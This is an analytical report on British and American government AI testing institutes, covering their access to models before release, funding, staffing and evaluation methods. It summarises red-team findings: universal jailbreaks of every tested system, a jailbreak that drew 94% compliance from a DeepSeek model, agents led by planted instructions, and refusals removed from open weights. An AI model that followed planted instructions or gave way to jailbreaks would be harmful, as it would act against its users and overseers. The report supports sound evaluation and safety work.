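When a company such as Z.ai publishes a model's weights, the institutes can download them, remove the model's refusals, retrain it and study it for as long as they like, without asking anyone. After release, they can therefore have the fullest technical access to models whose makers have made no agreement with them. They get access to closed American models before release, but see only what the company chooses to show them.

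On the number of days, the nearest thing to a public standard is the voluntary 30 days in President Trump's order of June 2026.

### More agreements, and few details

For about 20 months, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies whose testing agreements with the US institute had been announced. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The title of NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, shows that the testing was now for national security. Chris Fall, CAISI's new director, said the agreements would "help us scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment".

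The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also changed. The Commerce Department renegotiated them to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan, and a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships were continuing under the updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). A new administration could therefore rewrite the terms within two years of the first signature. The companies did not publicly object, and perhaps did not want to, but a regulator's powers would not normally change so easily.

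The two announcements together name five companies, and Meta is not among them. Google DeepMind was the first company known to have given the British institute an unreleased model, but it signed with CAISI about two years after Politico reported that. Until then, CAISI had no announced agreement that covered new Gemini models before they launched.

| Company | Announced testing agreement in Washington | Known to have given Britain a model before release |
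|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | Yes, by late 2024 |
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | Yes, by late 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Yes, by April 2024 |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | No public case found in the record |
| xAI | May 2026 | No public case found in the record |
| Meta | None in either announcement | Had not by April 2024 |

Britain also relies on voluntary agreements. The government signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, but these were broad statements of cooperation on public services and investment as well as security.

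The UK AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI, published in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 models since November 2023, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). That is almost double the figure from the previous January. However, the count includes open-source models and doesn't separate models the institute saw before release from those it tested afterwards, so it is better evidence of how much testing the institute did than of how much early access it had.

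In January 2026 a Member of Parliament asked the technology department whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let the institute test their latest models before deployment, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models the institute was testing or could test, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

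If the government named every model it had received, it would reveal unannounced products, and companies might stop sharing them. But because it doesn't name them, nobody outside government can tell whether the institute sees nearly all the frontier models or only a selection that suits the companies. The policy also hides whether any company has withheld a model.

Ministers relaxed the rule when they had good news. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. About a week later the UK government told business leaders in its *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) that the institute had already tested the model. A minister then told Parliament that the institute was one of the only labs in the world that had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models (Westminster Brief). Engagement could mean a full evaluation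 or a meeting. On 16 June a minister in the House of Lords was more precise, saying that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release (transcript in Westminster Brief).

By then the American government had shown that it could cut off such access. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. He used export controls, which restrict what a country's companies may supply to foreigners. Taken literally, the order would cover the staff of a British government laboratory. The minister in the Lords was talking about access before release, so the statement could be accurate whatever happened to the institute's access after 12 June.

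### Mythos 5.1

The UK AISI didn't get to test Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September 2026. Only approved partners could use the model, which Anthropic described in its announcement as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic had given the model to comparable American bodies for testing, and that this was the first time the British institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The second claim conflicts with Politico's April 2024 report that Claude 3 had been released without any British testing. Anthropic blamed the practical difficulty of testing in 2024, but by 2026 the British team had the skills and the working relationship,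 and the obstacle was its nationality.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. In the letter, which ITPro quoted, he wrote that Anthropic had said at the launch that the model was closed to every organisation outside the United States. He added that the institute still spoke to Anthropic every day and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quoted a passage in which he argued that the institute's relationships let it test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps".

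De Zoete's evidence supports part of that claim. In the same month, a company with one of the world's most capable models let the British test it before launch, and another company did not. But an institute that sees only one leading model can't compare it with the other, and it will struggle to prevent surprises, which is its purpose, if it can't examine the models its officials most want to see.

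UK officials took the episode more seriously than the director did, telling the Financial Times that it pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. On 9 September Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that only the US government would get to review frontier models. On the same day Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. The company was evidently willing to accept outside testers, so a general dislike of scrutiny doesn't explain why it left the British out.

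### The White House's request

A better explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before the models went to partners. The official justified the request by saying that the developers were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

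The request was reportedly that the UK AISI get a model only after the Americans had finished testing it. If they finished quickly enough, the institute might still get the model before the public did. This may be how it came to test GPT-6 Astra in advance under what the official called a standing policy, although nobody has said so publicly. In practice, a delay can still amount to a refusal. If the American review ends the day before launch, the British have no time to test the model before release, and customers will already be using it when they find any faults.

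The security argument has some force, because a model that can find weaknesses in software can find them in American government systems, and an administration would want to repair those before more people had the model. It is less clear why it would worry about the British government in particular, since the UK AISI had been testing such models for two years and had worked on joint reports with its American counterpart.

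Much of this rests on anonymous sources. Politico relied on a person familiar with the matter and the senior administration official, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House and the two companies either declined to comment or didn't answer. The request itself is fairly credible because officials in two governments described it to two news organisations, but the evidence on whether the companies obeyed it is weaker.

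Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied, citing Mythos 5.1. No such case is known for OpenAI. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro counted the Opus 5.5 release as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British, but it qualified this with "if confirmed", and neither company had replied to its questions. It is not publicly known whether the UK AISI saw any of the three models before launch.

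The British government neither confirmed nor denied the request. It told reporters that the institute "continues to work closely" with the US government and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials played down the likely effect. The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had been at the United Nations in New York that week promoting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and its institute as a leader in testing. He had met Trump two days before Politico's report appeared.

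### The return of access

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position, and that American developers could again give the UK AISI early access to their models without getting into trouble with the administration. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters' questions, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* noted that the Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan for the change.

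Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the restriction probably lasted longer. Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from the British since 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's story. If the senior official was right about "every new frontier model", the policy began even earlier.

Narayan gave the government's first detailed account in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. He said the institute's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", and that the government had been working with Washington and the companies for several weeks "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* has the longest extracts from the speech.

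He chose the word "retain" carefully, because it implies that the government had not lost access. Some press coverage used stronger words than the original report, which said the White House had asked two companies to wait. LBC wrote of a "ban", and Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration had "blocked" all testing bodies outside the United States. The Indian Express pointed out that ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, and that confirmation came from the director's letter.

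The only model Narayan named was Gemini 4 Argon, which Google makes. The test shows that the institute was working on a current American frontier model in October, but not that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had reportedly received the White House's request, had started sending their models again. Narayan didn't list the other models or say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1 by then.

When Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He announced no treaty, law or published agreement that would bind a later White House to the arrangement.

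## Did the institutes get the staff and money they needed?

The British institute got far more staff and money than the American one. The Associated Press reported on 30 November 2026, in a story carried by WSOC-TV, that the American institute's allocation was about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. The American one has lost staff and has had no permanent director since July 2026.

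### The British budget

Rishi Sunak's government gave the Taskforce £100 million in 2023 as a starting sum rather than a yearly budget. By June 2026, the AI Security Institute had a budget of £66 million per financial year, according to its *About* page.

Ministers then planned to spend slightly less than that. The institute's parent ministry is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its last full-year accounts, published in July 2026, show £240 million set aside for the institute within the research budget for the four years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year (DSIT, 2026). The two figures may not cover the same spending, but if they do, the institute was heading for a small cut even before inflation. The whole research budget was £58.5 billion, including £1.2 billion for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science.

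In the same month, Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT and began setting up a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, said that any such organisation would need 12 months to settle, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly. He wanted an assurance that the institute would keep its momentum.

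The government did at least respond to him with more money. On 24 October, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the promise came amid growing public worry about hacking, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during tests. The effect on the yearly budget depends on how long the £120 million must last. Spread evenly over the four years of the existing plan, it would raise the average from £60 million to £90 million a year. If the institute spent it all in two years, it would double the average for those years.

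The AI industry had lobbied for the increase. The trade body techUK asked for more institute funding in its submission before the Budget, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the result "a welcome win". The industry has reason to support a well-funded British tester, which lends credibility to the whole sector and can't block a release.

In the same package the Treasury announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in donated credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, not to test those companies' products, so accepting the credits creates less of a conflict of interest than it would at the institute.

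### Why testing costs money

In July 2026 the UK institute warned that, in tests of AI hacking, "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model uses computing power at every step of a long attack and on every new attempt, so a tester with a small budget has to stop it early and may wrongly conclude that it can't do the task. The institute therefore wanted anyone reading a result to know how much computing the testers had paid for.

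A publicly funded institute has an interest in making this argument, but the reasoning applies equally to companies that test their own models. It also means that if models keep getting better at long tasks, a flat budget will buy less testing each year.

The British institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing, which includes the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded computers for researchers, and the government's programme to build an exascale machine, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. Many other people also use this equipment, so its value shouldn't be counted in the institute's budget. The University of Bristol's Isambard-AI supercomputer began operating in July 2025, and DSIT committed £1 billion to increasing the research resource's capacity 20-fold. These machines are most useful for the institute's own research and for open-weight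 models, because closed models run on their owners' servers.

The institute also funds researchers outside government, with more than £15 million available in grants. The AI Security Institute announced that its Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, had raised £27 million with partners by February 2026 and was supporting 60 projects.

The table compares the two institutes, with a dash where a figure is missing. The British staff counts leave out people in policy, operations and strategy, so the total workforce is larger than shown.

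| Year | British budget | British technical staff | British computing power | American budget | American staff and computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million to start the Taskforce (UK government, 2023) | — | — | — | — |
| 2024 | — | More than 30 (UK AISI, May 2024) | — | — | — |
| 2025 | — | — | Isambard-AI launched in July (DSIT, July 2026) | — | — |
| 2026 | £66 million a year (AI Security Institute, June 2026) | More than 100 (DSIT, July 2026) | Priority access to over £1.5 billion of shared computing (AI Security Institute, June 2026) | About $10 million a year (Associated Press in WSOC-TV, November 2026) | — |
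| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £240 million in total (DSIT, July 2026), plus £120 million over an unclear period (HM Treasury, October 2026) | — | — | — | — |

The Associated Press's ratio implies a British budget of about $80 million a year. That roughly matches £60 million to £66 million, so the ratio probably leaves out the extra £120 million. If so, the gap between the two countries is about to widen.

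### Hiring outside the usual rules

British government departments normally have to fill posts through fair and open competition, which protects against favouritism but is slow. The people the institute wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 the institute took this problem to the Commission, which regulates recruitment.

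Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the Civil Service justify it. DSIT argued that it had to build the team quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The Commission agreed to try a new arrangement called "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for specified types of role, provided that it gave each of them several technical and behavioural interviews and reported back regularly. The Commission was satisfied with the results, raised DSIT's allowance for such hires, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

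The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists more senior appointments, including the institute's head of testing, appointed for 24 months, and its head of alignment. The evidence on less senior staff is less exact. In its *Response* to a freedom of information request, DSIT said that many of the department's recent exceptions were technical staff for the institute, with skills "not currently available to the Civil Service".

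The drawback of the exception is that these jobs are temporary. Institute adverts from 2024 offered contracts of 12 to 24 months. Someone who joined in spring 2025 for two years must leave or find a new arrangement in spring 2027, by which time a company may have made a better offer. The Commission's lists record arrivals but not departures, so they can't show how many people stay. AISI is clearly worried about retention. Its advert for a *Deputy Director Talent Operations* makes the successful candidate responsible for it, as well as for a team that seeks out researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies.

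### Who came, and what they earn

The institute has recruited well for its senior posts. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio sits on its advisory board.

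In two 2024 adverts for technical staff, the AI Safety Institute offered a large allowance on top of the basic salary. One post offered £85,000 to £115,000 a year, and the bottom of that range consisted of a £42,495 basic salary and a £42,505 allowance. A more senior post offered £105,000 to £135,000, of which £54,710 was basic salary and the remaining 48% to 59% was an allowance. Both jobs also came with a Civil Service pension, to which the employer contributes 27% on average.

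The ministry kept its normal pay scales and added a second salary on top. The total is high for the British public sector but far below what leading AI companies pay experienced researchers, who often receive shares as well.

The institute could probably afford to pay its technical staff more, even though its £66 million budget also has to cover managers, policy staff, computing and grants. Paying a hundred technical staff £135,000 each would cost £13.5 million a year before pensions, about a fifth of the budget. Public-sector pay rules, and the embarrassment of paying a researcher several times the prime minister's salary, seem to limit pay more than the budget does.

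There is less information about who has left, but the institute has changed director at least once recently. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that he had joined "only a few months ago". The institute's website still listed him as interim director in June 2026, but by September Henry de Zoete was writing to Parliament as director. The change caused no visible break in the work, and Ian Hogarth was still the institute's chair in June 2026.

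### What $10 million buys

The American institute started from a weaker position. Critics were already calling NIST's evaluation work unfunded in April 2024. The institute's allocation of about $10 million is small for its intended work. At $150,000 a year per employee in salary and benefits, the allocation would cover about 66 people and leave nothing for computing, travel or outside experts. A hundred employees, the size of the British technical team, would cost $15 million a year.

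The institute may have more resources than this. It can draw on specialists from other federal agencies, such as the National Security Agency, and Scale AI helped it build a chemistry benchmark. But the agencies can recall their staff, and a company that helps build the tests may also sell AI models itself.

The table doesn't include the institute's staff count. We can't estimate it from the number of published tests, because by August 2026 the institute had suddenly stopped publishing its test reports. It is clearer that the institute lost staff than how many it lost. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump returned to office. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported staff departures at the institute, in an article that America TeVé carried in Spanish, but it gave no number.

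OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law making it a permanent unit of NIST. Congress would still decide on spending separately, so the institute could become permanent and remain underfunded.

### Three heads in four months

The institute had three heads between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, lasted less than a week. The Associated Press reported that the government dismissed him. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which NDTV noted was then in a dispute with the administration. This explanation comes from the Post's reporting, not an official statement, but it fits the timing. If the Post is right, the officials who chose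 Burns either did not know about his time at Anthropic or did not think it mattered, and the White House overruled them.

Chris Fall replaced him later that month. Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term, then spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for federal agencies. Before moving to the institute, he was advising the deputy secretary of commerce. He was in charge when the institute signed its new testing agreements in May.

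Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason. A Commerce official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). That may be true, but the claim makes a second quick departure look planned, and the official made it only when Fall was leaving.

Arvind Raman, previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director of the institute. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as NIST director two weeks earlier, so he was running both the standards agency and the institute. He had reportedly spent several weeks assessing candidates for the permanent job, and the department expected to name someone "in the coming weeks".

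In November the Associated Press reported that the institute still lacked a permanent leader and that the head of its parent agency was still its acting director. An acting director with another full-time job is badly placed to fight for a bigger budget or to persuade a researcher to turn down a company's offer, even if a small organisation can work without a permanent head for a while.

The White House may also have taken some of the senior staff. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* says that the news website The Information reported a plan on 12 October to move three senior officials there, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The Associated Press described a smaller change in November. Two former government officials told it that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Losing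 three people would weaken a small institute much more than adding a reporting line. Some people hope that being closer to the president will bring the institute more attention and perhaps more funding, though no increase had followed by the end of November.

### Would experts work for government pay?

In Britain, sceptics were mostly wrong to predict that AI researchers would not leave the companies for a government salary, though they had good reason to think so. The institute grew from just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 by the summer of 2026, and it hired leaders with experience at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the government described the institute's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, 2025).

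But the sceptics were right that ordinary government terms would not be enough. Britain needed an allowance that roughly doubled the basic salary, and permission to skip the usual competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* puts AI specialists in the same category as staff urgently needed for Covid-19 contact tracing.

The institute also offers work that companies can't. Its staff advise ministers directly and can examine unreleased models from several competitors, while a company's own researchers mostly see their employer's. One employee quoted on the AI Security Institute careers page calls the technical work there "extremely motivating". A recruitment page will quote happy employees, but the growth in staff suggests that enough people find the work appealing.

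A narrower version of the prediction could still prove right. The number of technical staff is a poor guide to their seniority, and the institute might attract good researchers but not the very few whom companies will pay the most to keep. It may also lose people when their fixed terms end. The next two years will test retention better than the first three, when the institute was new and growing.

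The United States hasn't fairly tested the prediction that government salaries can't compete with those at AI companies. Burns had worked at Anthropic and still took the director's job, which he lost because of politics rather than pay. This is only one case, and a director's post carries prestige that an engineer's doesn't. But other researchers at Anthropic could reasonably conclude that their experience would count against them in Washington. Britain, by contrast, made a former OpenAI manager its institute's chief technology officer.

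Low pay may well have kept some American specialists away too. But the budget was so small, and so little has been published about the staff, that it is hard to separate the effect of salaries from the effects of having few posts and unstable leadership. Such instability would have made recruiting hard even with generous salaries.

### Institutes elsewhere

Britain claims to have the largest testing team of any national institute. Some of the others have kept costs down by building on an existing research centre, as Singapore did, or by using Britain's free Inspect software. New York State has adopted a similar model. Its Center for AI Responsibility and Research will draw on more than 80 researchers, who will stay at their own universities and institutes and use a shared state supercomputing programme called Empire AI, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim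 Co-Director* (2026). This brings expertise together quickly, and presumably cheaply if the universities keep paying the salaries. But researchers with other jobs may struggle to find time when a company offers a model for testing a week before its launch.

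## How good is their testing?

The institutes' expertise has to be judged by the tests they publish, because staff and money show only what they could do. UK AISI has published much more about its testing than CAISI, including papers and blog posts that explain its methods. CAISI has published fewer assessments and had stopped releasing test reports by August 2026. Most of the evidence below is therefore British, and it can't show how good CAISI's unpublished work is.

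### A simulated attack in 32 steps

UK AISI began testing models' hacking skills in 2023 by asking them questions in a chat. It then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of its attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

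Each of these challenges tests a single skill. A real attack on a company takes dozens of steps across many computers, and may take skilled people days or weeks. To approximate this, the institute built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that a model has to take over without human help. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to do the same.

The simulation starts after the intruder has got into the network, and the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the model has a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system with hacking tools already installed, plus some additional tools. A simple program carries out each command the model issues and returns the output, and the model then decides what to do next. When the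 record of the attempt becomes too long for the model to take in, the program replaces the older part with a summary that the model has written. The model is told when it has reached the final goal, but gets no hints about whether it is on the right track.

The institute divided the attack into 32 steps in advance and grouped them into nine milestones. They include exploring the network, stealing passwords and other credentials, moving from one machine to the next and working out how an unfamiliar program operates. The testers can check each step in the simulated network, so they don't have to judge the quality of the model's plan. A model that completes only 16 steps scores half marks.

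An attempt ends when the model finishes or has used 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Because a model can succeed once and fail the next time, the testers repeat the test from scratch and average the results. They gave the strongest models ten attempts each.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a later version of Mythos Preview, supplied by Anthropic, finished 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

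Ten attempts can show that a model is able to do something, but they are too few to rank similar models. If a model finishes 3 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. For 6 of 10, it is about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap, so on these figures alone, the later version of Mythos Preview might have been no better than the earlier one. But the later version also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated network built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed to finish it, which makes an improvement more likely.

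The institute was careful not to read too much into that earlier failure. Mythos Preview had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of Cooling Tower, so staff wrote that the result did not necessarily show that the model was weak at attacking industrial systems.

Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that GPT-5.5's launch did not cause a catastrophe. The British results give some support to the comparison, at least for the April version. The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because GPT-5.5 went on sale with safeguards in place that were switched off for the tests, and attackers may take time to use a new tool.

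### How quickly the models improve

UK AISI also estimates how fast AI models' hacking ability is growing. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. The institute assigns each task in a set of short, self-contained hacking challenges the time an expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

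The testers then fit a curve to the results of the best models over time. If the time horizon doubles every $d$ months, a horizon of $H_0$ today becomes

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

after $t$ months. In November 2025 the institute put $d$ at eight months, which would multiply the horizon by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024, and that pace would multiply it by almost six.

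Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both estimates. On the 4.7-month trend, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have grown to roughly 45 minutes by April 2026. But Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. The institute declined to say whether the two models marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump. That is reasonable, because two models released within weeks of each other can't show a trend.

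The institute itself lists the weaknesses of this estimate. Only six tasks are long, the longest takes 12 hours, and the institute has few human timings for them. The fit also depends on a small number of models, although in the estimate made before Mythos Preview, the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. METR's separate measurements of software work imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, which makes a large error less likely, though both organisations rely on similar reasoning about human time.

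A more debatable choice is the institute's cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt on these tasks, which it admits is low. The cap lets the institute compare models over the years, because without it the newest models succeed so often that their time horizons can't be calculated. But the absolute numbers understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the institute, studied how much this matters. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks with a far larger cap of 50 million tokens, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit. The effect varies by subject. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average for a set of very hard mathematics problems, while almost doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points for one set of programming tasks. The researchers concluded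 that testers should publish a curve of performance at different budgets instead of a single score.

### The Trends Report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 measured progress between 2023 and 2025. Over that period, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% to around 50%. Models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from under 5% two years earlier. The eight-month doubling time was one of the report's headline findings, but the institute replaced it with a revised estimate within about two months. A yearly publication can't keep up with changes this fast, so the institute's blog posts are a better guide to current models.

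The report also covers safeguards. The institute's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's refusals, and the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The government called this a roughly 40-fold improvement, though the testers still got round the protections of every system they tested. The time depends on the attackers' skill, but it puts a number on something that companies usually describe in words.

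The biology results measure uplift more directly than a written quiz for the model does. Non-experts with help from AI models were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory protocol for recreating a virus as people with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute used a real laboratory in this research.

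But a fivefold increase could mean a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, and those would call for quite different responses. Even with a good protocol, a dangerous project needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

### Persuasion

The institute also tests the persuasiveness of AI models on people. In its main study, published in *Science* in December 2025, almost 77,000 participants between them discussed more than 700 political issues with 19 models. The researchers compared how far participants' opinions moved under different conditions.

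Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring its arguments to the individual had less effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

This is some of the strongest research either institute has published, because the sample is large and the researchers measured people's opinions instead of asking a model how persuasive it was. Its weakness is that participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics. A campaign would first have to get voters to read its messages, and the experiments didn't measure how often it would succeed.

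The institute has also studied whether chatbots inform or misinform voters who use them to look things up, and how the phrasing of a question affects how likely a model is to flatter the person asking. These subjects belong to the "effects on society" part of its original brief, which gets less press attention than hacking.

### Inspect

Much of the British testing runs on Inspect, the institute's free framework, released in April 2024. It provides the code that model tests have in common, so testers don't have to write it each time. The tester supplies a set of tasks, a method for giving them to the model and a way of marking the results. The method can be as simple as asking a question, or it can give the model tools and let it work for hours. Marking can mean checking a hidden code, running the program the model wrote or asking a second model to grade an essay.

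This lets a tester replace one model with another while keeping everything else the same. McFadyen and colleagues did this with six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five sets of tasks, using one simple agent throughout. They ran each task five times with feedback on whether an answer was right and five times without. If they had built a special agent for each model, they could not have told how much of any difference in results came from the model.

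National institutes use Inspect, and METR moved its own software tests to it in January 2026. In November 2024 the British institute added a free collection of dozens of ready-made evaluations. It has since released companion tools, including Transect, which helps people follow what an agent did during a long attempt, and optstop, which ends testing early when the results are precise enough.

Shared software also makes joint work easier. In 2025 the international network of institutes ran an exercise on testing agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The participants cared more about learning how to test agents than about the models' scores.

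Because so many testers share Inspect, a fault in it could produce the same error everywhere. Publishing the code reduces that risk, since outsiders can check it. Using Inspect doesn't guarantee a good test, because testers still have to do the difficult work of choosing realistic tasks and drawing out everything the model can do.

### CAISI and the Chinese models

The American institute's best-known public tests compare Chinese models with American ones. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic, using 19 benchmarks. Its staff downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran the models on their own servers. The best American model did better than DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks.

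The security results were more striking. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents by planting hostile instructions in the material they were working on. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models.

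The method was broad, and the tests of planted instructions matter to any business that lets an agent read its email. But the comparison has two problems. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add filters around it, while anyone who downloads a model gets it without them, so part of a difference in safety may come from how a company distributes its model. CAISI's tests of downloaded weights are also little evidence of how safe DeepSeek's own app is, since the app's protections could be better or worse.

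The institute also belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry. This gives readers a reason to want enough detail to repeat the tests, though it isn't evidence of an error. Many of the benchmarks were public, so other laboratories could run them, but others were private.

In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested a more recent Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their preliminary assessment found that it trailed the leading closed American models on hacking. UK AISI's involvement makes this finding more credible, because it has less reason to favour American companies. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2 that summer. For that model, the British estimate of a lag in months is more useful than a ranking would be, because a government can plan around a delay of a few months but can do much less with the statement that one country's models are better.

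### Nineteen actions on the live internet

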